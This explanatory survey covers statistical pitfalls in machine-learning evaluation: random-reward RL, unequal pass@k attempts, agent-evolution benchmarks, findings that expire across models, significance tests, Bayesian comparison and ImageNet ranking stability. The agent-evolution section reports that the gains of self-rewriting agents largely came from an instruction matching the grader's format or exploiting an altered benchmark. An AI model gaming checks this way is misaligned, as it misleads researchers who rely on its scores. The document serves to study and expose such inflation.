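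Later work suggests that random rewards can change a model in a useful direction. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested two algorithms on a tiny problem with two options that earn the same reward on average. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, treated the options equally. GRPO, which many reasoning papers use, drifted towards whichever option the model chose more often at the start. Training with random rewards could therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which would help only if those tendencies were good. This fits the report in *Spurious Rewards* that such training often failed with the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to "model–task alignment", roughly how well a model suits the task before training.

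### Giving both models the same number of tries

Some comparisons were unfair in a simpler way. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question on one try, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

*Pass@k* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly at least once in k attempts, averaged over all questions. A model with a 30% chance on every question has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that papers repeatedly gave the trained model many attempts and the untrained one far fewer. Much of the apparent gain in such comparisons comes from the extra attempts.

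When Tu and colleagues matched the number of tries, the prompts and the dataset versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They also found that published and standardized scores for the same model differed, for example by 7.9 points for STILL-3 on AIME 2024. They caution that some of these gaps come from different metrics. Some papers, for instance, report the average over 32 or 64 tries, which makes a score more precise without raising it. Pass@64 instead counts a question as solved if any of the 64 tries succeeds.

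Comparing models at several values of $k$, the number of tries per question, can show what kind of improvement training produced. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR led the distilled model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one try, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The distilled model could already solve nearly as many questions given enough tries, and reinforcement learning made it succeed in fewer. For s1.1, which was trained on worked solutions, the lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points with one try to 13.5 with ten.

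A higher chance of success on the first try is still useful to anyone who wants one answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also add abilities that a model lacked. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which the model from before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one when both had the same number of tries. They also cite a study in which much longer training reportedly produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not.

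Training can also raise a score by making a model guess more. On a set of factual questions, the instruction-trained model Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, 17.4% and 17.1%. A metric that counts only correct answers would raise the second model's score for every lucky guess without lowering it for the additional errors. Models that learned from worked solutions also skipped far fewer questions, so the effect is not limited to reinforcement learning. More guessing doesn't explain every gain, however. DeepSeek-R1 answered more questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, and was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%.

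Tu and colleagues still judge reinforcement learning effective for tasks whose answers a program can check. But they want researchers to treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until experimenters give the compared models the same number of attempts, track skipped questions and check whether the model saw the test questions in training.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. In *agent evolution*, a program repeatedly tests an agent on a benchmark and uses the results to rewrite the material around a fixed model, such as its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks or the code that connects it to its tools.

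In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The proposed method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of how much scores vary, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. Zeng and colleagues then ran seven methods on four benchmarks with up to six models, for a total of 1,030 runs, and tested the agent from each run 8 or 16 times.

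These repeated tests separate two kinds of variance. One, $\sigma^2$, is the noise from testing a single finished agent. The other, $\tau^2$, measures how much the agents from different runs of the same method differ in true quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\Delta$ points at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

$$N = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

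runs of each method. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the combined standard deviation was typically about 4.1 points. A lead of 3.4 points then requires 23 runs per method, and on the other three benchmarks it requires between 5 and 19. A researcher who runs four methods once each on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one only 33% of the time, when a blind guess is right 25% of the time. On the other benchmarks the figure was 51% to 73%.

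Some published gains were 10 to 40 points, too large to come from this kind of luck. To explain them, Zeng and colleagues searched the rewritten instructions for the rule that seemed most responsible and added that one sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the sentence alone reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gain. It was typically an instruction to write the answer in the one format that the grading program accepted. In other cases it exploited a difference between the official benchmark and an altered version that a method's inventors had released.

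Zeng and colleagues then repaired the evaluations, by restoring the official version or accepting correct answers in any format, and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Chandak and colleagues could not make this comparison, which applies the better test to the agent both before and after the improvement. Rerunning some of the methods on the repaired benchmarks did not recover the gains. On several benchmarks, the original agent scored so well after the repair that it had little room to improve. The audit deliberately covered the largest gains, so it can't show how many of the smaller ones had the same cause.

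Some of the rewritten instructions were real improvements. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of instructions and tried each set 16 times on each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The best set solved 57.5% of the tasks, compared with an average of 49.2%, but much of this lead could be the winner's curse. With 160 tries per set, each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good sets could lead by as much as 10 points. A more careful analysis picked the best set for each task and found that the resulting score was 3.3 points higher than equally good sets would have produced by chance.

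However, the methods could not reliably identify the better sets. After one test of each, the higher-scoring of two sets was the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Having a language model judge the agent's work did not help either. Over complete runs of two evolution methods, the scores used to choose between versions rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues retested the same versions on the same tasks, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

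This part of the evidence comes only from Terminal-Bench, where agents' results are especially noisy. Zeng and colleagues did not test methods that evolve an ordinary program with a repeatable score, where evaluation is less noisy.

### Findings that expire

Open-RS's gains failed a retest on the same model. A finding about language models can also stop holding because people now use different models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates and compared the trend's value for September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

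| Verdict | Share of the 50 findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less) | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 34% | Social biases, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 16% | |
| Strengthened | 6% | Preferring its own answers when acting as a judge |

One of the expired findings dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations, although some still do.

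Walters and Wilder measured GPT-3.5, so the behaviour of a model from 2026 is no evidence that their 55% figure was wrong. Only a retest of GPT-3.5 under the original conditions could show that. The broader statement that language models invent most of their citations was a reasonable summary in 2023, but it has expired and would mislead a reader now. The verdicts describe the trend across models, so an expired effect may still be strong in a particular model.

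The 44% cannot be generalized to all research on language models, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, many of which concern failures that developers had strong reasons to fix. This choice also makes it harder to distinguish findings that no longer hold from findings that were wrong originally. Researchers tend to cite striking effects, which are more likely to be exaggerated, so some of the weakened effects may have been smaller than reported from the beginning.

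Retesting the original models would separate the two explanations, but companies often withdraw them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models in late May and early June 2026, and by 17 August ten were no longer available. An earlier version of the paper had wrongly described models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as structurally inaccessible. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer were missing a deadline in the testing software, so the conclusion was wrong from the start, regardless of any later changes to the models.

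*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that one new release can change a ranking of models, while a finding about how far students trust AI may stay informative for much longer. It recommends that researchers name the exact system they tested and date their claims. Without those details, a claim such as "Large language models achieve 68%" seems to describe whatever models exist when someone reads it, although the figure came from one model at one time. Rankings of methods can also become outdated as models change. For example, a method that stops a model from inventing citations is of little use once models rarely invent them.

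Many comparisons test models that are already old by the time the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median age of the tested model was 474 days. Turner (2026), in the commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of OpenScholar, a system for summarising scientific literature. Its developers reported that it invented fewer citations than a leading model, but that model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Turner advises researchers to post their results before peer review. In 2024, the median age of the tested models was 226 days in preprints and 504 days in journal articles.

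## How to tell whether one method is better than another

Cedar's inventors will always have noisy scores, so they have to decide whether those scores justify saying that Cedar beats Birch. They can make two mistakes. A *false positive* is an announced improvement that doesn't exist, and other teams may waste months building on it. A *missed improvement* is a real one that they drop because the scores look inconclusive. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter standard of evidence makes false positives rarer and missed improvements more common.

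### Significance, size and power

A difference between two methods is *statistically significant* if a difference at least that large would rarely occur when the methods are equally good. The threshold is usually a p-value below 0.05. The *effect size* is how large the difference is, such as one method's lead in percentage points. *Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Considering only one of the three can be misleading.

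Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the lead. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, compared a simple classifier called naive Bayes with a refinement of it, AODE, on a dataset about hepatitis. With 15 scores for each method the p-value was 0.077, and with 100 it was 0.048. The average difference was only 0.2 percentage points, which few users would notice. A large difference can also be due to chance, as with the three Greek reasoning models that differed only in their seeds but were up to 7.7 points apart.

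Suppose Cedar's true lead is half a point, and the difference between a Cedar run and a Birch run has a standard deviation of one point. With five pairs of runs, a standard test has only about a 14% chance of detecting the lead (its power), so a team learns almost nothing from a nonsignificant result. If the result is significant, the measured lead will typically be more than twice the true one, because smaller leads usually don't reach significance with so few runs. The team would need 34 pairs for an 80% chance of detection. High power doesn't protect against an unfair comparison, though. If Birch is untuned, a high-powered experiment will reliably detect a lead that comes from the difference in tuning.

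### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues proposed a rule based on how often method A scores higher than method B when a researcher reruns both under new conditions. They call this the *probability of outperforming*, and it is 0.5 for equally good methods. The procedure has six steps:

1. Vary as many sources of chance as possible, including the data split, the starting weights and, if affordable, the tuning.
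2. Pair the runs, so that A and B get the same split each time.
3. Run at least 29 pairs.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which A wins.
5. Draw a new set of pairs from the existing ones at random, with repetition, and recalculate the share. Do this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.
6. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

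If Cedar wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 69% and the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so it passes. With 19 wins it would fail. The 0.75 threshold applies to the upper end of the interval, so Cedar can pass with a share of 69% because 75% is still within the interval. If it won 600 of 1,000 pairs, the interval would be about 57% to 63%, and Cedar would fail because the improvement would be too small to matter under the rule.

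The threshold compares the lead with the noise, so it can't show whether the lead is useful. If the scores hardly vary, Cedar could win every pair by only 0.05 points and still pass easily. Researchers still have to decide how large a lead is useful.

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that aims to miss only 5% of improvements at the threshold:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(0.75 - 0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 28.9.$$

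The formula gives 29 runs per method if A's probability of beating B is 0.75, and 181 if it is 0.6. It was made for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only in matched pairs uses less information, so 29 pairs are somewhat too few. If A's true probability of winning is 0.75, it will win fewer than 20 of 29 independent pairs about 17% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

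Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule on simulated scores, using the variation they had measured on their five tasks. They compared it with two rules that require a lead of about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement.

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough lead in a single run | About 10% | About 75% |
| Large enough lead in the average of 50 runs | Under 5% | About 90% |
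| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

Averaging 50 runs does badly in this simulation because the threshold is fixed. When two methods' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a lead of 0.95 standard deviations gives the better method a 75% chance of scoring higher. A rule that requires a lead of two standard deviations will miss most such leads, no matter how precise the measurements are. A t-test adjusts its threshold to the noise and the number of runs, so the simulation is strong evidence against fixed thresholds but no evidence that the new rule beats a t-test.

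The 30% applies even to a shorter version of the experiment, in which the researcher tunes each method once and then varies everything else. For 100 runs and a search over 200 settings, this takes 300 trainings per method. The ideal version repeats the search for every run and takes about 20,000. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 21 hours for 100 runs of the shorter version and 1,070 hours for the ideal one. The ideal version missed fewer improvements, but few researchers could spare that much computing time.

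### Why t-tests on cross-validation find too many differences

In ten-fold *cross-validation*, a researcher divides a dataset into ten parts and uses each part in turn as test data, training on the other nine. Any two of the training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the ten results are not independent. An ordinary t-test treats them as if they were. For $R$ paired differences with mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, it calculates

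$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{1/R}}.$$

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that adds the ratio of test examples to training examples:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{1/R + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences that have a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4 points. The ordinary t-test gives $t = 4.42$ and $p = 0.000055$. With nine times as many training as test examples, the corrected test gives $t = 1.73$ and $p = 0.091$. More repetitions on the same dataset wouldn't make the corrected result significant if the mean, standard deviation and split ratio stayed the same. The corrected standard error can't fall below $4 \times \sqrt{1/9} \approx 1.33$ points, so $t$ can't rise above 1.88, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

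The correction is approximate because, as Benavoli and colleagues note, no unbiased estimate of the correlation between folds exists. For algorithms that a researcher can run ten times, Dietterich instead proposed dividing the data into halves at random, using each half once for training and once for testing, and repeating this five times. For algorithms that can run only once, he recommended McNemar's test. Later researchers found his five-times-two test unsatisfactory and preferred the corrected t-test.

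Overlap also affects the confidence interval for the probability of outperforming. The interval treats the 29 pairs as independent, although every split reuses the same articles. It describes results on new splits of that collection and is too narrow for a claim about new articles.

The data can also create dependence. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease prediction, compared two protocols that each made a prediction for every record. Because one patient can have several records, it resampled whole patients to calculate confidence intervals.

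### Tests over many datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) treats each dataset as one observation when testing a claim about many kinds of data. Overlap between folds then matters less, because researchers use the folds only to estimate one score per dataset. Demšar advises against an ordinary t-test on these scores because a two-point lead may mean different things on different datasets, one extreme dataset can dominate the result, and with fewer than about 30 datasets the test requires the differences between the two methods' scores to be normally distributed.

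He recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for two methods. In one example he compared C4.5, a decision-tree method, with a version in which he tuned the minimum number of examples in each leaf of the tree. The tuned version was better on ten of 14 datasets, worse on two and equal on two. To apply the test, rank the 14 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and add up the ranks for each method. Here the sums are 93 and 12. With $T$ as the smaller sum and $N$ as the number of datasets,

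$$z = \frac{T - N(N+1)/4}{\sqrt{N(N+1)(2N+1)/24}} = \frac{12 - 52.5}{15.9} \approx -2.54,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.011. Splitting the ties evenly, the sign test sees 11 wins in 14 and gives 0.057. The Wilcoxon test finds stronger evidence because the two losses were small.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the *Friedman test*, which checks whether the methods' mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. He applied it to four versions of C4.5 on the same datasets:

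| Version of C4.5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Leaf size and pruning tuned | 1.96 |
| Leaf size tuned | 2.00 |
| Pruning tuned | 2.89 |
| Neither tuned | 3.14 |

The Friedman test was significant, so at least some versions differ. To find out which, the Nemenyi test calculates a *critical difference*, the smallest gap in mean rank that counts as significant. For $k$ methods it is

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 2.569\sqrt{\frac{20}{84}} \approx 1.25.$$

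The largest gap in the table is 1.18, so the test finds no significant difference between any two versions. But if Demšar had planned only to compare each tuned version with the untuned one, he would have needed three comparisons instead of six and could have used *Holm's procedure*. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so both versions with a tuned leaf size are significantly better than the untuned one. The same scores support a stronger conclusion if the researcher planned fewer comparisons, which is a good reason to write down the comparisons before running the experiment.

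Researchers often draw the result as a *critical-difference diagram*, which places methods along a line by mean rank and uses bars to join those the test can't distinguish. Joined methods may still differ in quality, because a bar means only that there isn't enough evidence to tell them apart.

When a test uses mean ranks, whether it finds a significant difference between two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) took two classifiers from a set of seven and compared them alongside every possible pair of the other five. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten groups and not in the other three, although their scores were the same throughout. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) therefore replaced the Nemenyi test with pairwise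 Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction, as does *The UCR Time Series Archive*. The archive's creators advise a Wilcoxon test partly "to satisfy reviewers", although they think many of the problems with t-tests come from having too few datasets and would largely disappear with more than 30.

These tests have little statistical power with the three to five datasets in a typical paper. Even if one method wins on all five, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test both give a p-value of 0.0625. For such cases, Bouthillier and colleagues mention an alternative by Dror and colleagues, who test each dataset separately, correct for the number of tests, and accept a method only if it improves on every dataset.

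### Bayesian comparison

Benavoli and colleagues want researchers to abandon significance tests and directly calculate the chance that method A is better than method B. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that chance is 97%. A *Bayesian* analysis calculates it by assigning initial probabilities to a range of possible differences, then updating them with the scores. They also define a *zone of practical equivalence*, within which a difference is too small to matter. For classifiers, they suggest one percentage point in either direction.

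In the example with an average lead of 2.5 points and a corrected p-value of 0.091, under the neutral starting assumptions that Benavoli and colleagues use, there is about an 85% chance that the leading method is better by more than a point, a 14% chance that the two methods are practically equal, and a 1% chance that the leading method is worse by more than a point. These probabilities are more useful than "not significant" to someone who has to choose a method today.

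Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all. The table compares the results of the corrected t-test with those of the Bayesian analysis, which required a probability above 95%.

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

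The Bayesian analysis did not confirm, or reversed, more than a quarter of the significant results, mainly because it required a difference of more than a point. It could also find two methods equivalent, which an ordinary significance test can't do. In the clearest case, a Wilcoxon test over all 54 datasets found a highly significant difference between a decision-tree method and a slightly modified version of it, while the Bayesian analysis gave a probability of practically 100% that the two were equivalent.

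Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, applied this approach to the six part-of-speech taggers that Gorman and Bedrick had tested on random splits. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times on each of the two collections of newspaper text, then fitted one model to both sets of results. The model predicts what would happen on a new dataset. For each of 50,000 plausible versions of the model, they recorded the most likely outcome. These are the results for neighbouring taggers, with differences of up to about 0.2 points in accuracy counting as equivalent:

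| Comparison | First is better | Practically equal | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Collins and LAPOS | 12% | 62% | 27% |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| NLP4J and Flair | 15% | 6% | 80% |

The Stanford tagger's disputed lead over LAPOS probably doesn't matter for overall accuracy. But on words absent from the training data, Stanford did better in 77% of cases, which is a reason to prefer it for tagging text with many new names.

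Flair beat NLP4J on every random split of both collections, yet the model gives it only an 80% probability of being better. This caution is reasonable because two datasets provide little evidence about a third. The two collections also share much of their text, so even 80% may be too high for text that isn't from a newspaper. The result also depends on the width of the zone, which Szymański and Gorman matched to the confidence intervals in the earlier study. They recommend basing it instead on how much human annotators disagree, or on how many errors a later program can tolerate.

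### Objections to significance tests, and replies

Benavoli and colleagues object that no two methods are exactly equal, so a test of exact equality will always reject the hypothesis given enough data. This is right for large collections of datasets, as the two decision-tree methods show. It is less of a problem on a single dataset, where further repetitions eventually stop adding power to the corrected t-test. A researcher can also test against a margin instead of zero. The Parkinson's study used such a test to check whether a panel of 50 genetic probes was at most slightly worse than one of 1,000. Testing against a margin serves nearly the same purpose as a zone of practical equivalence.

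They also object that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary. Their own 95% threshold is equally conventional, and a Bayesian also has to choose a zone and starting assumptions. But they show how to derive the threshold from how bad a wrong decision is compared with making no decision. If it is 20 times as bad, a researcher should decide only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20, which gives a threshold of 95%. A company choosing between two methods that are equally cheap to use would lose little by being wrong, and could reasonably act on a probability of 60%.

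The strongest objection to significance tests is that people misread the results. Many take a p-value as the probability that the methods are equal, and a non-significant result as proof that they are. For one dataset, the corrected t-test and the Bayesian analysis with neutral assumptions use the same probability curve, so the Bayesian analysis gets no extra information from the scores. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference between the methods' scores, next to the smallest difference that matters, would prevent most of these misreadings.

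### A robust protocol on three budgets

A robust protocol puts these pieces in order:

1. Write down the claim, the smallest lead that matters, the datasets, the metric, the baselines and the decision rule before seeing any scores.
2. Give each method a suitable search space and the same tuning budget, and tune without the test data.
3. Run the methods in pairs on new splits with new seeds, and keep the runs that fail.
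4. For each dataset, report the average lead, a confidence interval that allows for overlapping data, and the share of pairs won.
5. For a general claim, test across datasets, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a second metric or one dataset fewer, and claim only the differences that persist.
7. Publish every score, the search spaces and the code.

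Suppose Cedar's inventors want to follow this protocol and can try 20 settings per search. The table shows the combined number of training runs for Cedar and Birch.

| Budget | Datasets | Experiment on each dataset | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | One search per method, then 29 paired runs | 98 |
| Medium | 6 | The same | 588 |
| Large | 20 | 29 paired runs, each with its own search | 24,360 |

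Suppose Cedar wins 20 of 29 pairs on News with the small budget, with an average lead of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.6 points between pairs. Cedar then passes the rule of Bouthillier and colleagues. But if each test set contains a tenth of the articles, the corrected 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.17 to 0.77 points. The inventors can say that Cedar, with the settings they found, usually beats Birch when they split this collection again, but not yet that it would win on new articles, after another search, or on other kinds of text.

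The medium budget allows a cautious general claim. If Cedar has the higher average on all six datasets, the Wilcoxon test gives $p = 0.031$. A single loss, however small, would raise $p$ to at least 0.0625. A lucky search matters less than before, because it affects only one dataset in six. But if Cedar's true lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of two points, Cedar needs an average lead of about 3.6 points to have an 80% chance of winning on all six. With six datasets, the test can therefore confirm a large advantage but will miss most small ones.

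With the large budget, the inventors can measure the effect of tuning on each dataset and report separate results for, say, long and short documents. But with only 20 datasets, they would still miss a real one-point average lead more than 40% of the time. The same total computation would cover about 248 datasets if each got only as much as it does under the medium budget. That would test a general claim much better, if that many suitable datasets existed.

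No budget in the table is enough to explain why Cedar wins. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes five claims that each need new evidence: a score, a lead over baselines, an explanation of the lead, success on new kinds of data, and progress on the real problem. A leaderboard normally supports at most the first two. To test whether Cedar wins because it handles long documents better, its inventors would have to remove the part meant to help with long documents and rerun the comparison.

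### Does rigour favour rich laboratories?

A university team may be unable to train its method 29 times, let alone 24,360 times. If conferences required the larger number, only companies could publish. This is a good argument against holding every paper to one standard, but a weaker argument against rigour, because much of the protocol needs no extra computation. Researchers can fix the decision rule beforehand, publish every score, and change the data split along with the seed without adding any training runs.

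Weak protocols also favour better-funded laboratories. A laboratory that can test 27 versions of a model and publish the best result benefits much more from the winner's curse than one that can test only a single version. Requiring both to report how many versions they tested would help the smaller laboratory.

The objection is strongest for large language models, where one pretraining run can use up the whole budget. A team can repeat the experiment on smaller models, but the dispute over Muon shows that a lead at one size may shrink at another. A single large run can support a claim about the trained model, but not about the method. A company that buys access to a finished model is similarly limited because it can vary the test data but not the training.

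### What papers do now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure may differ for papers that propose new methods rather than benchmarks. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper.

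In Demšar's earlier survey of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003, between a quarter and a half of the papers comparing classifiers each year used some overall procedure to decide which was best. The surveys cover different kinds of papers, so they don't prove a decline, but they give no sign that 20 years of advice made statistical comparison routine.

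Oh proposes a less demanding remedy, which is to match the wording to the evidence. At major conferences, often more than 30% of accepted papers mention the state of the art in their abstracts. Oh suggests that authors with a narrow lead instead write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report the share of datasets won and the size of the effect. Reviewers would check the wording, and leaderboards would show win rates or confidence intervals next to the averages. Medicine has a precedent in CONSORT, a checklist of what authors should disclose about how they ran a clinical trial.

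One objection is that engineers only need the model with the best average. Oh accepts that an average is useful for choosing a model, but not that it establishes broad superiority. For example, a model with the best average over 57 school and university subjects may still be a poor chemistry tutor. Another objection is that experienced researchers already know how noisy rankings are. Oh partly agrees, but replies that this knowledge hasn't changed what they write, because authors who hedge their claims compete against authors who don't.

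The proposal needs no new experiments, so even the poorest laboratory can follow it. Without new experiments, though, it can't reveal an untuned baseline or a lucky seed, because their effects are already part of the published scores. Oh also calls a required win rate of 60% more lenient than the 75% of Bouthillier and colleagues, but the two aren't comparable, because Oh's figure is a share of datasets and theirs is a share of reruns on one dataset. A method could win every rerun on the News dataset and still lose on most other datasets.

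## Evidence that rankings often hold

Researchers already had reason to doubt many of the rankings they re-evaluated, so the reversals don't show how often published rankings are wrong. Some rankings have held up well. For example, the part-of-speech taggers mostly kept their order on random splits. The best evidence of stable rankings comes from image classification, where researchers have compared dozens of models on new photographs.

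### New photographs for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had competed on the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, and had often tuned their models directly on those images. If this had caused serious overfitting, the newest models should have lost most of their lead on previously unused images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets with the procedures used for the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. At least ten online workers checked each photograph, and the final test set contained 10,000.

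Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order changed little. These are some of the more than 60 models they tested on ImageNet:

| Model | Original accuracy | Original rank | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 23 | 66.1% | 24 |
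| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 30 | 65.3% | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A one-point lead on the old images therefore grew to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and a one-point lead in the CIFAR-10 experiment grew to about 1.7. Overfitting would have shrunk the leads. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that reusing the test set raised every model's score by the same amount, but that would not have affected the ranking.

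They think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. To check, they made two more ImageNet test sets from photographs that the workers had agreed on more often. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for the other, although the images in all three sets had correct labels.

They also give a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, its accuracy on the test set is

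$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, classifiers with skills of 1.0 and 1.1 score 76.0% and 78.2%. If the mean difficulty $\mu$ rises to 0.5, they score 63.8% and 66.4%. Both lose about 12 points, and the better one's lead grows slightly. No change in difficulty can reverse their order, because the model represents each classifier's ability with a single number. If a new dataset requires a different skill, the order can change.

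Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers may have used it mainly to check whether a new model beat the previous best, which reveals little about individual test images. REUSE, the framework for self-improving programs, restricts feedback in a similar way. Alternatively, standard training procedures may produce such similar models that there is little room to overfit. The experiment provides no evidence for one explanation over the other.

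### A dataset unlike ImageNet

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed the classes, the source of photographs and the trained models, all of which Recht and colleagues had kept the same. Its dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like the part of ImageNet that researchers normally use, but none of the classes are the same. The images come from LAION-5B, which has more than five billion captioned images from the web. Software chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell ImageNot images from ImageNet images was right for 97% of them.

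Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new dataset, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as ConvNeXt. To avoid adjusting the experiment until it gave the expected ranking, they fixed the tuning rules beforehand. Each design had the same number of tuning runs and started from its ImageNet settings, which the researchers changed only if a model failed to train.

All nine model designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. After dividing each score by AlexNet's score on the same dataset, the correlation between the two datasets was 0.99. Researchers who had competed on ImageNot instead would probably have recognised the same major improvements.

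### Hardt's argument

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems uses these results to explain why benchmarks have worked at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Statistical theory requires researchers to keep test data locked away. Machine-learning researchers put theirs online and reused them constantly, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. The theory therefore can't explain the success of benchmarks.
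2. Absolute scores don't carry over to other data. ImageNet models also did much worse on LAIONet, a recreation of ImageNet from web images that Shirali and Hardt describe in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*.
3. The order of models does carry over, even to a dataset as different as ImageNot.
4. Benchmarks did help the field to make progress, so their main scientific product must be rankings and not scores.

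Hardt develops this view in a book on the science of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers today's benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but thinks researchers can fix them.

The first two steps are well supported. The third is true of the ImageNet models as a group, but most papers make claims about only two or three methods near the top of a table. A benchmark can reliably identify large improvements, which may be all that progress requires, but still be a poor guide to whether Cedar beats Birch by half a point.

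### Neighbours in the table

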